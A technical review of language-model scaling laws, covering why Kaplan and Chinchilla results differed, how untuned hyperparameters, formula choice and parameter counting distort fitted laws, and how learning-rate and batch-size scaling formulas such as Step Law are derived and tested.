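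The hyperparameter search trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that the experiment then found to be best, so the tuned settings could favour that ratio. Porian and colleagues think this unlikely, because the original settings already suited runs with more tokens per parameter, which had enough steps. The OpenWebText2 results give them some support, since those runs used settings tuned only on RefinedWeb. Their experiments are also much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues', and all the problems they found shrink with scale. A sweep of larger models might therefore have given the right exponent without fixing those problems.

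### What the tuning cost

The hyperparameter search took 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a third more than the 1.54 × 10²⁰ for one scaling experiment with a constant learning rate, but its results were used in two such experiments, one on each data set. Matching a cosine schedule to every run would have nearly doubled the compute for each experiment, to 2.99 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, because each run would then give a measurement at only one amount of compute. Leaving out the decay therefore saved more compute across the two experiments than the search used.

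Porian and colleagues could have found similar settings with 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a fourteenth of what their full search used, by limiting it to models of at most 57 million parameters and using a simple rule for β₂. A team starting from nothing would not know in advance that such a small search was enough. The full search used a lot of compute relative to the scaling experiment, but only about 1/2,900 of the compute used to train Chinchilla, the kind of large model that such experiments are meant to plan.

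### The effect of counting parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same conclusion mostly by algebra. If a transformer's ratio of width to depth is fixed, its embedding table grows in proportion to width, and the rest of the network grows with the cube of width. Writing N for the parameters outside the embeddings, the total is

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

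The sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models give ω ≈ 47,500, so embeddings make up half of a model whose N is about 10 million. Pearce and Song put this total into Hoffmann and colleagues' law:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/D^β

For a large model the correction hardly matters, and the exponent for the best N is still β/(α + β), which is 0.51 with Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients. In a very small model most of the parameters are embeddings, so the term for model size behaves like N^(−α/3) and the exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76. The relation between the best N and compute is therefore a curve, and a straight line fitted to its lower part is too steep. Pearce and Song simulated training curves over Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes, from under 1,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients and 0.74 with Hoffmann and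 colleagues'.

They also trained five tiny models, from 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. They then varied the training method and counted all the parameters each time:

| Learning rate | Schedule | Exponent for N |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all models | Constant | 0.58 |
| Best for each model | Constant | 0.49 |
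| Best for each model | One cosine length | 0.46 |
| Best for each model | Six cosine lengths | 0.49 |

Using six cosine lengths instead of one raised the exponent slightly, although Hoffmann and colleagues thought this change had lowered it. Choosing the learning rate for each model had three times as large an effect.

Counting explains nearly all of the discrepancy in Pearce and Song's simulation, but 0.13 out of 0.34 in Porian and colleagues' experiments. Pearce and Song were trying to explain an exponent of 0.73, which already included the adjustment for batch size. Their simulated losses came from Hoffmann and colleagues' law, so the simulation could not show any effect of a long warmup. It also included far smaller models, for which the embeddings matter most. Later random searches over many hyperparameters at once suggested that the method of counting matters little.

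### Settings that papers leave out

Both teams could look for causes because Kaplan and colleagues had described their training in some detail. Many later papers give less. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a law:

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the law's variables | 36 |
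| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| Measured scores or saved models | 17 |

Of the papers that reported how many data points they used to fit a law, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most did not meaningfully test their law.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer tested how much such choices matter by refitting Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to three sets of runs: Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction, Porian and colleagues' data, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Among their own models, the best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest and 0.001 for the largest. Using one rate for all sizes produced a very different law from using the best rate for each run.

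The fitting error did not reveal which runs were poorly tuned. Of the learning-rate options tested, a fixed rate of 0.001 gave the lowest fitting error, and a fixed rate of 0.004 gave the closest match to Hoffmann and colleagues' law. A close fit and agreement with a well-known result are therefore both poor evidence that the underlying runs were well tuned.

The choice of runs also had a large effect, so a sweep designed around a preferred ratio can end up confirming it. When Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer fitted the law only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio came out below 18 above 10²² FLOPs, and when they used only runs with at least 22, it came out above 22. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the result substantially.

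Runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters are particularly uninformative, because model size and data rise together and their effects are hard to separate. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), laws fitted to such runs predicted the loss poorly at other ratios. On average, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78 percent of the variation, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50 percent.

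The fitting algorithm also adds uncertainty. Starting it from Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients nearly reproduced the published law, but a wider search found coefficients that fitted better. Kaplan and colleagues' formula was even harder to fit. Every variation of the procedure that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer tried implied that the best amount of data was a single token. One reason may be that the algorithm can leave constants at their starting values, as it did with two of the four constants in 183 of the 900 fits of that formula in the 2026 study of coverage.

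### When the formula changes the advice

Even with well-tuned runs and a good fitting algorithm, a scaling law still depends on the choice of formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has no term for an interaction between model size and data, so doubling a given amount of data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested this assumption with about 1,000 models, which took roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. For each model size, they compared the loss after D tokens with the loss after √2 times as many. The subtraction removes everything that depends on model size alone and leaves only the effect of data. This effect followed a power law in D, but its exponent changed with the size of the model. They therefore proposed a law called Farseer:

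L(N, D) = G(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

In Farseer's law, G, B and A are smooth functions of N with three constants each, so the law has nine constants instead of five. In the Farseer fit, the exponent for data falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to 0.19 for one with 10 billion. On runs outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

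Farseer implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. Li, Zheng and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use high ratios. This is weak support, because lower running costs also give developers a reason to train a small model for longer than is compute-optimal.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, took 404 of the Farseer runs and found the same kind of interaction. Larger models gained more from additional data. Their formula represents this with only one new constant, the exponent k:

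L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Fits to the Farseer runs gave a k of 0.41 to 0.45, and fits to Videau and colleagues' own grid of 134 runs gave 0.31. For models larger than those in the fit, the new exponent cut the average prediction error from 1.48 to 0.47 percent on the Farseer runs and from 0.83 to 0.39 percent on Videau and colleagues' runs.

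Videau and colleagues also fitted the formula using only small models trained for various lengths and models of various sizes trained briefly, which took about a tenth of the compute of the full Farseer grid. Its average error for larger models was 0.89 percent, still lower than that of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fitted to the full grid.

Raising the sum to a power does not change where its minimum lies, so the equation for the best allocation stays the same. But A, B, α and β take different values when k is free, which changes the allocation the equation gives. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to the Farseer runs, gives about 380 tokens per parameter, or a model with 94 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Skaling formula, fitted to the same runs, gives between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, or a model with roughly 290 to 410 billion parameters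 trained on 8 to 12 trillion tokens. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the law, reaching the same loss would take about 2.2 times as much compute at 380 tokens per parameter as at 30.

Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but by the run sizes they list, it is nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the grid and about 300 times the largest additional run they kept for testing. On the additional runs, which come closest to a test at scale, the two formulas had almost the same average error, 2.46 percent for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and 2.31 percent for Skaling.

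Within the range of the data, estimates of the loss slope made without any scaling formula support Skaling, with the best ratio falling roughly as C^−0.14 as compute C grows. But Videau and colleagues find that the Skaling formula gives a rising ratio on their own grid. They conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and architecture, and add that the tuning recipe can also shift the apparent optimum.

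Refitting can show that a recommendation is fragile. If two reasonable formulas fitted to the same runs lead to different recommendations, the runs do not determine which one to follow. Refitting is not enough to show which recommendation is right at a scale that none of the runs reached. Someone has to do the search that the law was supposed to replace, by training models with different ratios at much higher compute.

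Refits cannot easily settle which formula predicts best. Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent when Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted it, but 2.43 percent when Videau and colleagues refitted it to a smaller part of the same collection of runs and predicted similar large runs. They tried several fitting methods, including the original one, and found none that fit substantially better. Farseer has nine constants to determine, so the result may depend heavily on which runs are available.

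### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, so researchers should stop estimating them and study the coefficients. Their argument combines three mechanisms:

- **Training time.** A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the predictions become confident, the gradients shrink in a way that makes the remaining loss fall as the cube root of training time. If each step uses new text, data can stand in for time.
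- **Width.** A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to width m.
- **Depth.** Layers do similar work and their errors partly average out, which gives a loss inversely proportional to the number of layers ℓ.

The law is then

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Since N is about 12m²ℓ, one can look for the shape with the lowest loss at a given N. At that shape the width is c_m/(2c_ℓ) times the depth, and the last two terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3). Because model size and data then have the same exponent, the best ratio is constant:

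D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

Liu and Gore fitted versions of this law to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, to the Farseer runs and to Pythia, a family of eight public models. The fits were good. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four of the Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They left out Hoffmann and colleagues' runs with very little data and, when fitting width and depth, the two smallest Pythia models. A theory of large, well-trained models can justify those exclusions, but they also remove the points where the theory is most likely to fail.

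The Farseer runs have now supported four different trends:

| Formula fitted to the Farseer runs | Best tokens per parameter as compute grows |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' sum | Nearly constant |
| Farseer | Rises |
| Skaling | Falls |
| Sum with both exponents fixed at 1/3 | Constant |

A good fit to these runs is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind a formula. Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification. A competing family of theories traces the exponents to patterns in the data, which would make the exponents differ between kinds of text. One such theory predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that this theory describes an earlier stage of training. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews over 50 studies and concludes that scaling laws do not always carry over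 between architectures and training strategies. Liu and Gore's theory can accommodate much of this variation if only the coefficients differ.

Fixed exponents would make extrapolation much safer, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters at small scale would also be the best at large scale, but tuning would still be necessary. The ratio depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, so a 10 percent error in that quotient changes the recommended ratio by about a third. c_D depends on the learning rate and batch size, which is why some other laws replace D with separate terms for the number of steps and the batch size. The Pythia models have a higher c_D and a higher recommended ratio than the others, and Liu and Gore think the models' large, constant batch size may be part of the reason.

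## What a law in model size and data leaves out by construction

Even if all language models shared the same exponents, a law in N and D could not supply a learning rate, because the formula has no variable for one. Write the expected loss as g(N, D, x), where x stands for everything except model size and amount of data: the learning rate, batch size, architecture, data mix and so on. The ideal scaling law is the lowest value of g at each N and D:

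L(N, D) = min over x of g(N, D, x)

Lourie and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual scaling law formula "omits the hyperparameters" and so describes the tuned frontier, meaning models whose other settings are already as good as they can be.

### What the minimum discards

Near its lowest point the surface has a simple shape, which Lourie and colleagues described in 2025:

g(N, D, x) ≈ L(N, D) + ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*)

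Here x* is the best x, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. Both can change with N and D. The result of a single run also includes noise from the random seed, with standard deviation σ. A law in N and D describes only L, so it leaves out x*, H and σ.

Two families of models can fit the same scaling law but differ in how much a poorly chosen learning rate raises the loss. Suppose that only the learning rate needs tuning and that both families have the same lowest loss at every N and D. A law fitted to the best runs is then the same for both. Suppose also that the curvature of the loss in the natural logarithm of the learning rate is 0.01 in the flat family and 1 in the sharp one. If a developer misses the best learning rate by one unit of the logarithm, a factor of about 2.7, the loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 in the flat family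 and by 0.5 in the sharp one. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, lowering the loss by that same 0.5, from 3.5 to 3.0, takes three doublings of model size. To stay within 0.005 of the best loss in the sharp family, the developer has to set the learning rate within about 10 percent of the best value.

The law also omits how many directions in hyperparameter space affect the loss. This number is the rank of H, called the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. In a random search, the share of settings within a small ε of the lowest loss is proportional to ε^(γ/2). Dividing ε by four therefore halves the share of good settings if γ is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if γ is 3.

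Without knowing σ, the standard deviation of the loss across seeds, a developer whose run finishes 0.01 above the law cannot tell whether the settings were poor or the seed was unlucky. Luck also affects the best result more as the search covers more settings. Among 256 equally good settings, the luckiest run would finish about 2.8σ below the true loss on average, compared with 1.0σ among four.

Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments give an idea of the combined effect of these omissions. They fitted a law to the best runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and it predicted the best losses at 268 million parameters with a typical error of 0.004 bits per character. When they predicted the loss of every reasonably good configuration from N and D alone, the typical error was 0.14, about 30 times larger.

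### One configuration at each size

In practice nobody computes the minimum, as Porian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Ideally, they write, L(N, D) is the loss of the best architecture of size N after the best possible training on D tokens. In their experiments, they consider only one configuration for each N and D. That configuration came from architecture search and optimiser tuning done before the sweep, partly by other people in earlier work.

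Let r(N, D) be the settings that a recipe prescribes at each size. A sweep with that recipe measures

g(N, D, r(N, D)) = L(N, D) + δ(N, D)

where δ is the tuning gap, which is never negative. Fitting a curve to these measurements gives a law for the recipe. It is also a law for the frontier only if δ is zero everywhere.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, build this split into their formula. They trained models at five compute budgets, with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each model size. They fitted a base surface to the best run in each grid, then used all the runs to fit a second term for the loss added by a worse learning rate or batch size. Even the base surface is a frontier only over learning rate and batch size. They kept the optimiser, schedule shape and data fixed, so in those respects the surface describes one recipe. Any real law has the same limit,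 because its runs are tuned only over the settings that somebody searched.

### How a tuning gap distorts the fit

A second invented example shows that poor tuning can make a forecast too optimistic. The excess loss is the part of the loss above the irreducible loss E. Suppose that on the frontier, with ample data, it is 1.00 at 10 million parameters and 0.50 at 100 million. It halves with every tenfold increase in size, so the exponent is log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 and the excess loss at 10 billion parameters is 0.125. A weak search misses the frontier by 0.20 at the small size and by 0.02 at the larger one, giving measured values of 1.20 and 0.52. The fitted exponent is then 0.363, and the forecast at 10 billion is 0.098, which is lower than the 0.125 that the best possible settings would reach. A developer who trained a perfectly tuned model at that size would see it miss the forecast and conclude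 that something had gone wrong.

The forecast falls because the error is larger at the small size, which makes the fitted line steeper. Lourie and colleagues (2026) show that when the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the predicted log loss is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. In this example the weights are −2 for the small model and 3 for the larger one. The 20 percent error at 10 million parameters therefore lowers the forecast by 31 percent, while the 4 percent error at 100 million raises it by only 12 percent. With four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond them, the weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1, so bad tuning at the second size would not affect the forecast.

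The effect of a tuning gap depends on how the gap changes with scale and on whether E is known. In the table, the fits with E known use the models with 10 million and 100 million parameters, while the fits that estimate E also need a model with 1 billion. All the numbers are invented.

| Tuning gap at 10M, 100M and 1B | Exponent, E known | Forecast at 10B, E known | Exponent, E fitted | Forecast at 10B, E fitted | Excess loss the recipe reaches at 10B |
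|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 0.125 | 0.301 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Constant: 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Shrinking: 0.20, 0.02, 0.002 | 0.363 | 0.098 | 0.404 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Growing: 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.276 | 0.151 | 0.359 | 0.238 | 0.285 |

A constant gap of 0.20 in loss does little harm if the formula has a free constant. The fitted E comes out 0.20 too high, but the exponent and the forecast are still right for that recipe. In a formula without a free constant, such as Kaplan and colleagues', the gap flattens the fitted slope.

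A shrinking gap makes the slope too steep only if the gap shrinks faster than the excess loss. If the gap were always 20 percent of the excess loss, the coefficients A and B would be 20 percent too high and the exponents would be correct. When the gap does shrink faster, the forecast is too low if E is known. If E is fitted instead, the steeper curve levels off at a floor 0.078 too high, which makes the forecast too high.

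If E, the loss floor, is known, a growing gap makes the fitted slope too shallow. If E is fitted too, it absorbs most of the gap and comes out 0.167 too high, which makes the rest of the curve look too steep. In both cases, the recipe's loss at 10 billion parameters is higher than forecast.

Suboptimal hyperparameters can also produce the predictable loss trend that Porian and colleagues read as a sign of good ones. If they raise the loss by a constant amount at every scale, or by a constant share of the excess loss, the trend is equally predictable.

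### When the gap changes the allocation

A tuning gap changes the best split between model size and data only if the gap differs between models trained with the same compute. In Porian and colleagues' tuned recipe without learning-rate decay, the gap may have depended mostly on compute, since it grew with compute but the exponent for model size was still close to 0.5.

If the extra loss from poor tuning shrinks mainly with more data, the fitted data exponent β is too large. The best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), so an inflated β makes the predicted size too large at high compute. With α and β both at 0.35, the power is 0.50. If poor tuning raises the fitted β to 0.45, the power becomes 0.56, and over a thousandfold increase in compute the predicted size ends up about 1.5 times too large. Kaplan and colleagues' large fixed batches had this kind of effect because they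 most harmed runs with few tokens. Extra loss that shrinks mainly with model size has the opposite effect.

### Which kind of gap to expect

If a developer runs an equally weak search at every size, the gap will probably shrink, because random searches find good settings more often in larger models. Reusing the same settings on larger models can widen it. In Wang and colleagues' fit for the Qwen3.5 architecture, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to model scale raised to the power 0.408 when the amount of data is fixed. A rate that is right for one model is 2.6 times too high for a model ten times larger, and 6.5 times too high for one a hundred times larger. The surface also becomes flatter, but only by about 16 percent for each tenfold increase in model scale. By their formula, the added loss for the model a hundred times larger is about four times that for the model ten times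 larger.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a growing tuning gap in models that train repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. They reproduced an earlier recipe that keeps the learning rate and weight decay fixed at every scale. The law fitted to it gave a lowest loss of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and a higher loss with more compute. The lowest achievable loss cannot rise with compute if developers are free to leave some of it unused. In their own fit, the best weight decay grows 2.5-fold when the model is ten times larger and 4.6-fold with ten times as many passes through the data. When they used rules to adjust both settings and averaged the predictions of several models, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. Part of that gain comes from the averaging rather than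 the tuning.

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) spent about 79 percent of their compute on the runs that lower the learning rate at the end of training. Rütte and colleagues had argued earlier that this decay changes the final loss only by a constant factor, which would let researchers skip it and correct for it afterwards. But when Ajroldi and colleagues compared losses before and after decay, the improvement varied with model size, data, learning rate and batch size. It was generally larger with high learning rates and small batches. A law fitted to undecayed runs may therefore have a different shape from one fitted to finished models.

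### Forecasts for a fixed recipe

For a developer who intends to use the same recipe for the large model, a law for that recipe is a valid forecast of what it will achieve. It may be more useful than a frontier law, which predicts a loss that a developer with only one full-size run may fail to reach. But the forecast holds only if, as the model grows, the rule for choosing the settings stays the same and the tuning gap continues along the trend in the small runs.

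The condition held and then failed in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They froze their fitted laws and trained four larger models with up to about ten times the largest compute in the sweep. These models had 9 to 13 tokens per parameter, similar to those in the sweep, and every prediction was within 0.5 percent. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, or roughly 130 tokens per parameter, with a different warmup. The law overestimated the loss in all eleven runs by about 1 percent on average, which is a large error given that the measured losses differed from one another by only 1 percent. The settings with the lowest predicted loss had the highest measured loss, and the best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one for the same batch size. Because the warmup and the ratio of tokens to parameters changed together, the experiment does not show which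 caused the errors.

A recipe can also stop working when only the model's size changes. Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate rule gives a negative rate for very large models, which a developer would notice. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) reports a failure that is harder to spot. It describes two-layer networks of increasing width trained on an artificial task. Although the networks used the parameterisation behind μTransfer, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the rate that had worked up to that point was clearly worse for wider networks. A sweep of narrower networks might not have revealed the shift.

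Anyone who uses a published law needs to know the recipe behind it, but about a fifth of the papers surveyed by Li and colleagues did not describe theirs.

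## Grid sweeps of learning rate and batch size

A training recipe can set some hyperparameters with formulas, called hyperparameter scaling laws, instead of fixed values. Researchers tune small models thoroughly, fit a formula to the best settings, and use it to choose settings for a model too large to tune.

### From a grid to a formula

Researchers usually start with several small model sizes N and amounts of training data D. For each combination of N and D, they train the model once with every pair of values in a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They fit a smooth, bowl-shaped surface to the losses in each grid, calculate its lowest point, and then fit a power law to the lowest points from all the grids.

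The bowl is a quadratic surface. With u for the logarithm of the learning rate and v for the logarithm of the batch size, it is

L(u, v) = c₀ + c₁u + c₂u² + c₃v + c₄v² + c₅uv

At the lowest point the slope is zero in both directions, which gives two linear equations:

2c₂u + c₅v = −c₁

c₅u + 2c₄v = −c₃

Solving the two equations together gives the best pair of settings, which can lie between grid values. If the developer has already fixed the batch size, only the first equation applies, and the best learning rate is at u = −(c₁ + c₅v)/(2c₂). The coefficient c₅ is usually negative, so the best learning rate rises with the batch size.

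The last step uses logarithms to turn the power law η* = cN^αD^β, where η* is the best learning rate, into a linear equation:

ln η* = ln c + α ln N + β ln D

Ordinary least squares then finds the three constants. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* applies the same steps to weight decay.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published formulas of this kind with its DeepSeek LLM in 2024. As Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) recount in *Power Lines*, DeepSeek estimated the best settings at small scale and extrapolated them as power laws in compute alone:

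η* ≈ 0.3 C^−0.125

B* ≈ 0.29 C^0.327

B* is the best batch size in tokens. With ten times the compute, the learning rate falls by a quarter and the batch size roughly doubles. At equal compute, these formulas give the same settings for a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time. DeepSeek noticed that the best settings varied slightly with the split between model size and data, and in later sweeps they varied a lot.

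### The effect of longer training

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, isolated the effect of training length. They trained more than 250 models of 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 25 to 800 billion tokens, nearly all with batches of half a million tokens. For each model they tried learning rates from about a quarter to four times the one OpenAI had used for a GPT-3 model of that size, then fitted a parabola to the losses. The best rate was always lower for longer training. For the smallest model, it fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00061 at 100 billion and 0.00021 at 400 billion.

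For models of at least 760 million parameters, they fitted

η* = 0.00155 N^−0.23 D^−0.32

with N and D in billions. Ten times as much data roughly halves the best learning rate. The formula also explained 98 percent of the variation in the best rates of a 7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. It does not hold for very small models, however. Between 25 and 100 billion tokens, the best rate of the 50-million-parameter model fell with an exponent of about −0.67, twice as steep.

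On that small model, Bjorck and colleagues fitted a separate power law to the best learning rates at the three shortest training lengths and used it to predict the best rates for longer ones. The predictions were within about 15 percent of the actual best rates, up to 800 billion tokens. The best rate for 100 billion tokens would have been more than 3.5 times too high at 800 billion.

They also argued that Meta had trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 with too high a learning rate, 0.0003 instead of 0.000115. But Llama-1 used batches of 4 million tokens, eight times the standard size in their experiments. Under a common rule of thumb, the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. If their own Llama runs used the standard size, this rule would raise their estimate to about 0.00033 and remove the apparent error.

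### Step Law

The largest published sweep of learning rate and batch size produced a pair of formulas called Step Law. Li and colleagues at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours. The models had 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and each trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. The grid had eight learning rates, from about 0.0007 to 0.0078, and batch sizes from 32,768 to about 4.2 million tokens.

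For each N and D, the loss formed a bowl with a broad, nearly flat bottom. The positions of the lowest points gave

η* = 1.79 N^−0.713 D^0.307

B* = 0.58 D^0.571

Here N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and B* is again in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens:

- η* = 1.79 × (10⁹)^−0.713 × (10¹¹)^0.307 ≈ 0.0016
- B* = 0.58 × (10¹¹)^0.571 ≈ 1.1 million tokens

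The run would take about 90,000 steps, each on roughly 540 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

Li and colleagues left this combination of N and D out of the fit and used it as a test. They trained 120 models of that size with different learning rates and batch sizes, which by the 6ND rule took about an eighth of the compute used for Gopher. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.094 percent above the best they found. They also tested earlier formulas:

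| Formula | Learning rate | Batch size (tokens) | Loss above the best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.00035 | Depends on the loss | 0.951% |
| Bjorck and colleagues | 0.00036 | Not given | 0.925% |
| DeepSeek | 0.0008 | 1.8 million | 0.926% |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.0021 | 1.6 million | 0.371% |
| Step Law | 0.0016 | 1.1 million | 0.094% |

These small percentages matter because loss falls so slowly with scale. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, a model of this size would need about 3 percent more training tokens to make up for a loss that is 0.094 percent too high, and about 38 percent more to make up for one that is 0.93 percent too high.

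The test favours Step Law because it used the same training recipe as the sweep that produced Step Law. The other formulas came from different recipes, and changing one setting can move the optimum. Many developers lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, whereas Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.00001 regardless of the peak. When they tried the more common schedule, the best peak rate was lower, because a high peak left the final rate too high. A formula based on that schedule will therefore tend to give too low a peak rate for Step Law's recipe.

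Li and colleagues also tested the formulas on other data and architectures. The predicted settings gave losses within 0.25 percent of the best on a bilingual corpus and two mixtures with more computer code, and within 0.5 percent for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These results support using the formulas beyond the original data and architecture, although the tests covered only small models.

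### Does more data call for a higher or a lower learning rate?

Li and colleagues' Step Law raises the learning rate as data grows, with an exponent of 0.307, while Bjorck and colleagues' formula lowers it, with an exponent of −0.32. They differ mainly because Bjorck and colleagues held the batch size fixed, so more data meant more training steps, and longer runs benefit from a lower learning rate. Li and colleagues let the best batch size grow with the data, and larger batches call for a higher learning rate.

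Ajroldi and colleagues found both trends in a single set of runs for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. They trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and set the largest model aside for testing. When they tuned learning rate and batch size together, the best values followed

η* ∝ N^−0.417 D^0.086

B* ∝ N^0.145 D^0.460

With the batch size fixed and only the learning rate tuned, the best learning rate scaled with exponents of about −0.54 for N and −0.25 for D. With ten times as much data, the best learning rate therefore rises by 22 percent if the batch size also grows to its best value, and falls by 44 percent if the batch size stays the same.

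The two results are numerically consistent. In a simplified version of the fixed-batch model, the best learning rate near the middle of the tested range is roughly proportional to B^0.80 N^−0.53 D^−0.24. Substituting the formula for B* gives an exponent for D of 0.80 × 0.460 − 0.24 = 0.13, close to the 0.086 in the joint fit. The exponent for N is −0.41, almost the same as the −0.417 in the joint fit.

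In a small experiment in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) found that the best learning rate fell with longer training and rose with batch size. They trained a 160-million-parameter model, holding the learning rate constant after warmup. With batches of 32 sequences, the best rate dropped from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens. At 5 billion tokens, the best rate was 0.001 for batches of 32, 0.003 for 128 and 0.01 for 512.

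In DeepSeek's formula, the learning rate falls as compute grows, even though the batch size rises. Shulgin and colleagues suggest that this is largely because DeepSeek enlarged its models along with the data, and larger models need lower rates. Step Law is consistent with that explanation, since its learning rate also falls, as C^−0.20, when N and D both grow as the square root of compute.

Results differ on whether the jointly tuned learning rate should rise with data at a fixed model size. In Shulgin and colleagues' theoretical analysis it falls slowly, while Ajroldi and colleagues measured a much weaker rise than Step Law's. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) reports that when weight decay is also tuned, the best learning rate hardly changes with the amount of data, and the best weight decay falls instead. The sign of the exponent therefore depends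 on which other settings the researchers vary.

A developer who must choose a batch size to suit the hardware should use a formula for the best learning rate at that batch size. On the 1.7-billion-parameter test model, Ajroldi and colleagues' joint formulas missed the lowest points of the fitted bowls by 28 percent for learning rate and 10 percent for batch size, on average. They missed the best individual runs by 37 and 22 percent. Part of this error arises because the bowls are flat, which makes their lowest points hard to locate but also means that small misses barely raise the loss.

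### The critical batch size

Because large batches let a run finish sooner, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data may not be the most practical one. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off for a model that has to reach a particular loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and D the number of tokens the run needs. S_min is the number of steps it would need with extremely large batches, and D_min is the number of tokens it would need with very small ones. The critical batch size is B_crit = D_min/S_min. Since D = BS, the equation reduces to

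D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit)

| Batch size | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of B_crit | 1.25 D_min | 5 S_min |
| B_crit | 2 D_min | 2 S_min |
| Four times B_crit | 5 D_min | 1.25 S_min |

Raising the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by 60 percent and requires 60 percent more data. Another fourfold increase cuts that reduced number of steps by only 37.5 percent and requires two and a half times as much data.

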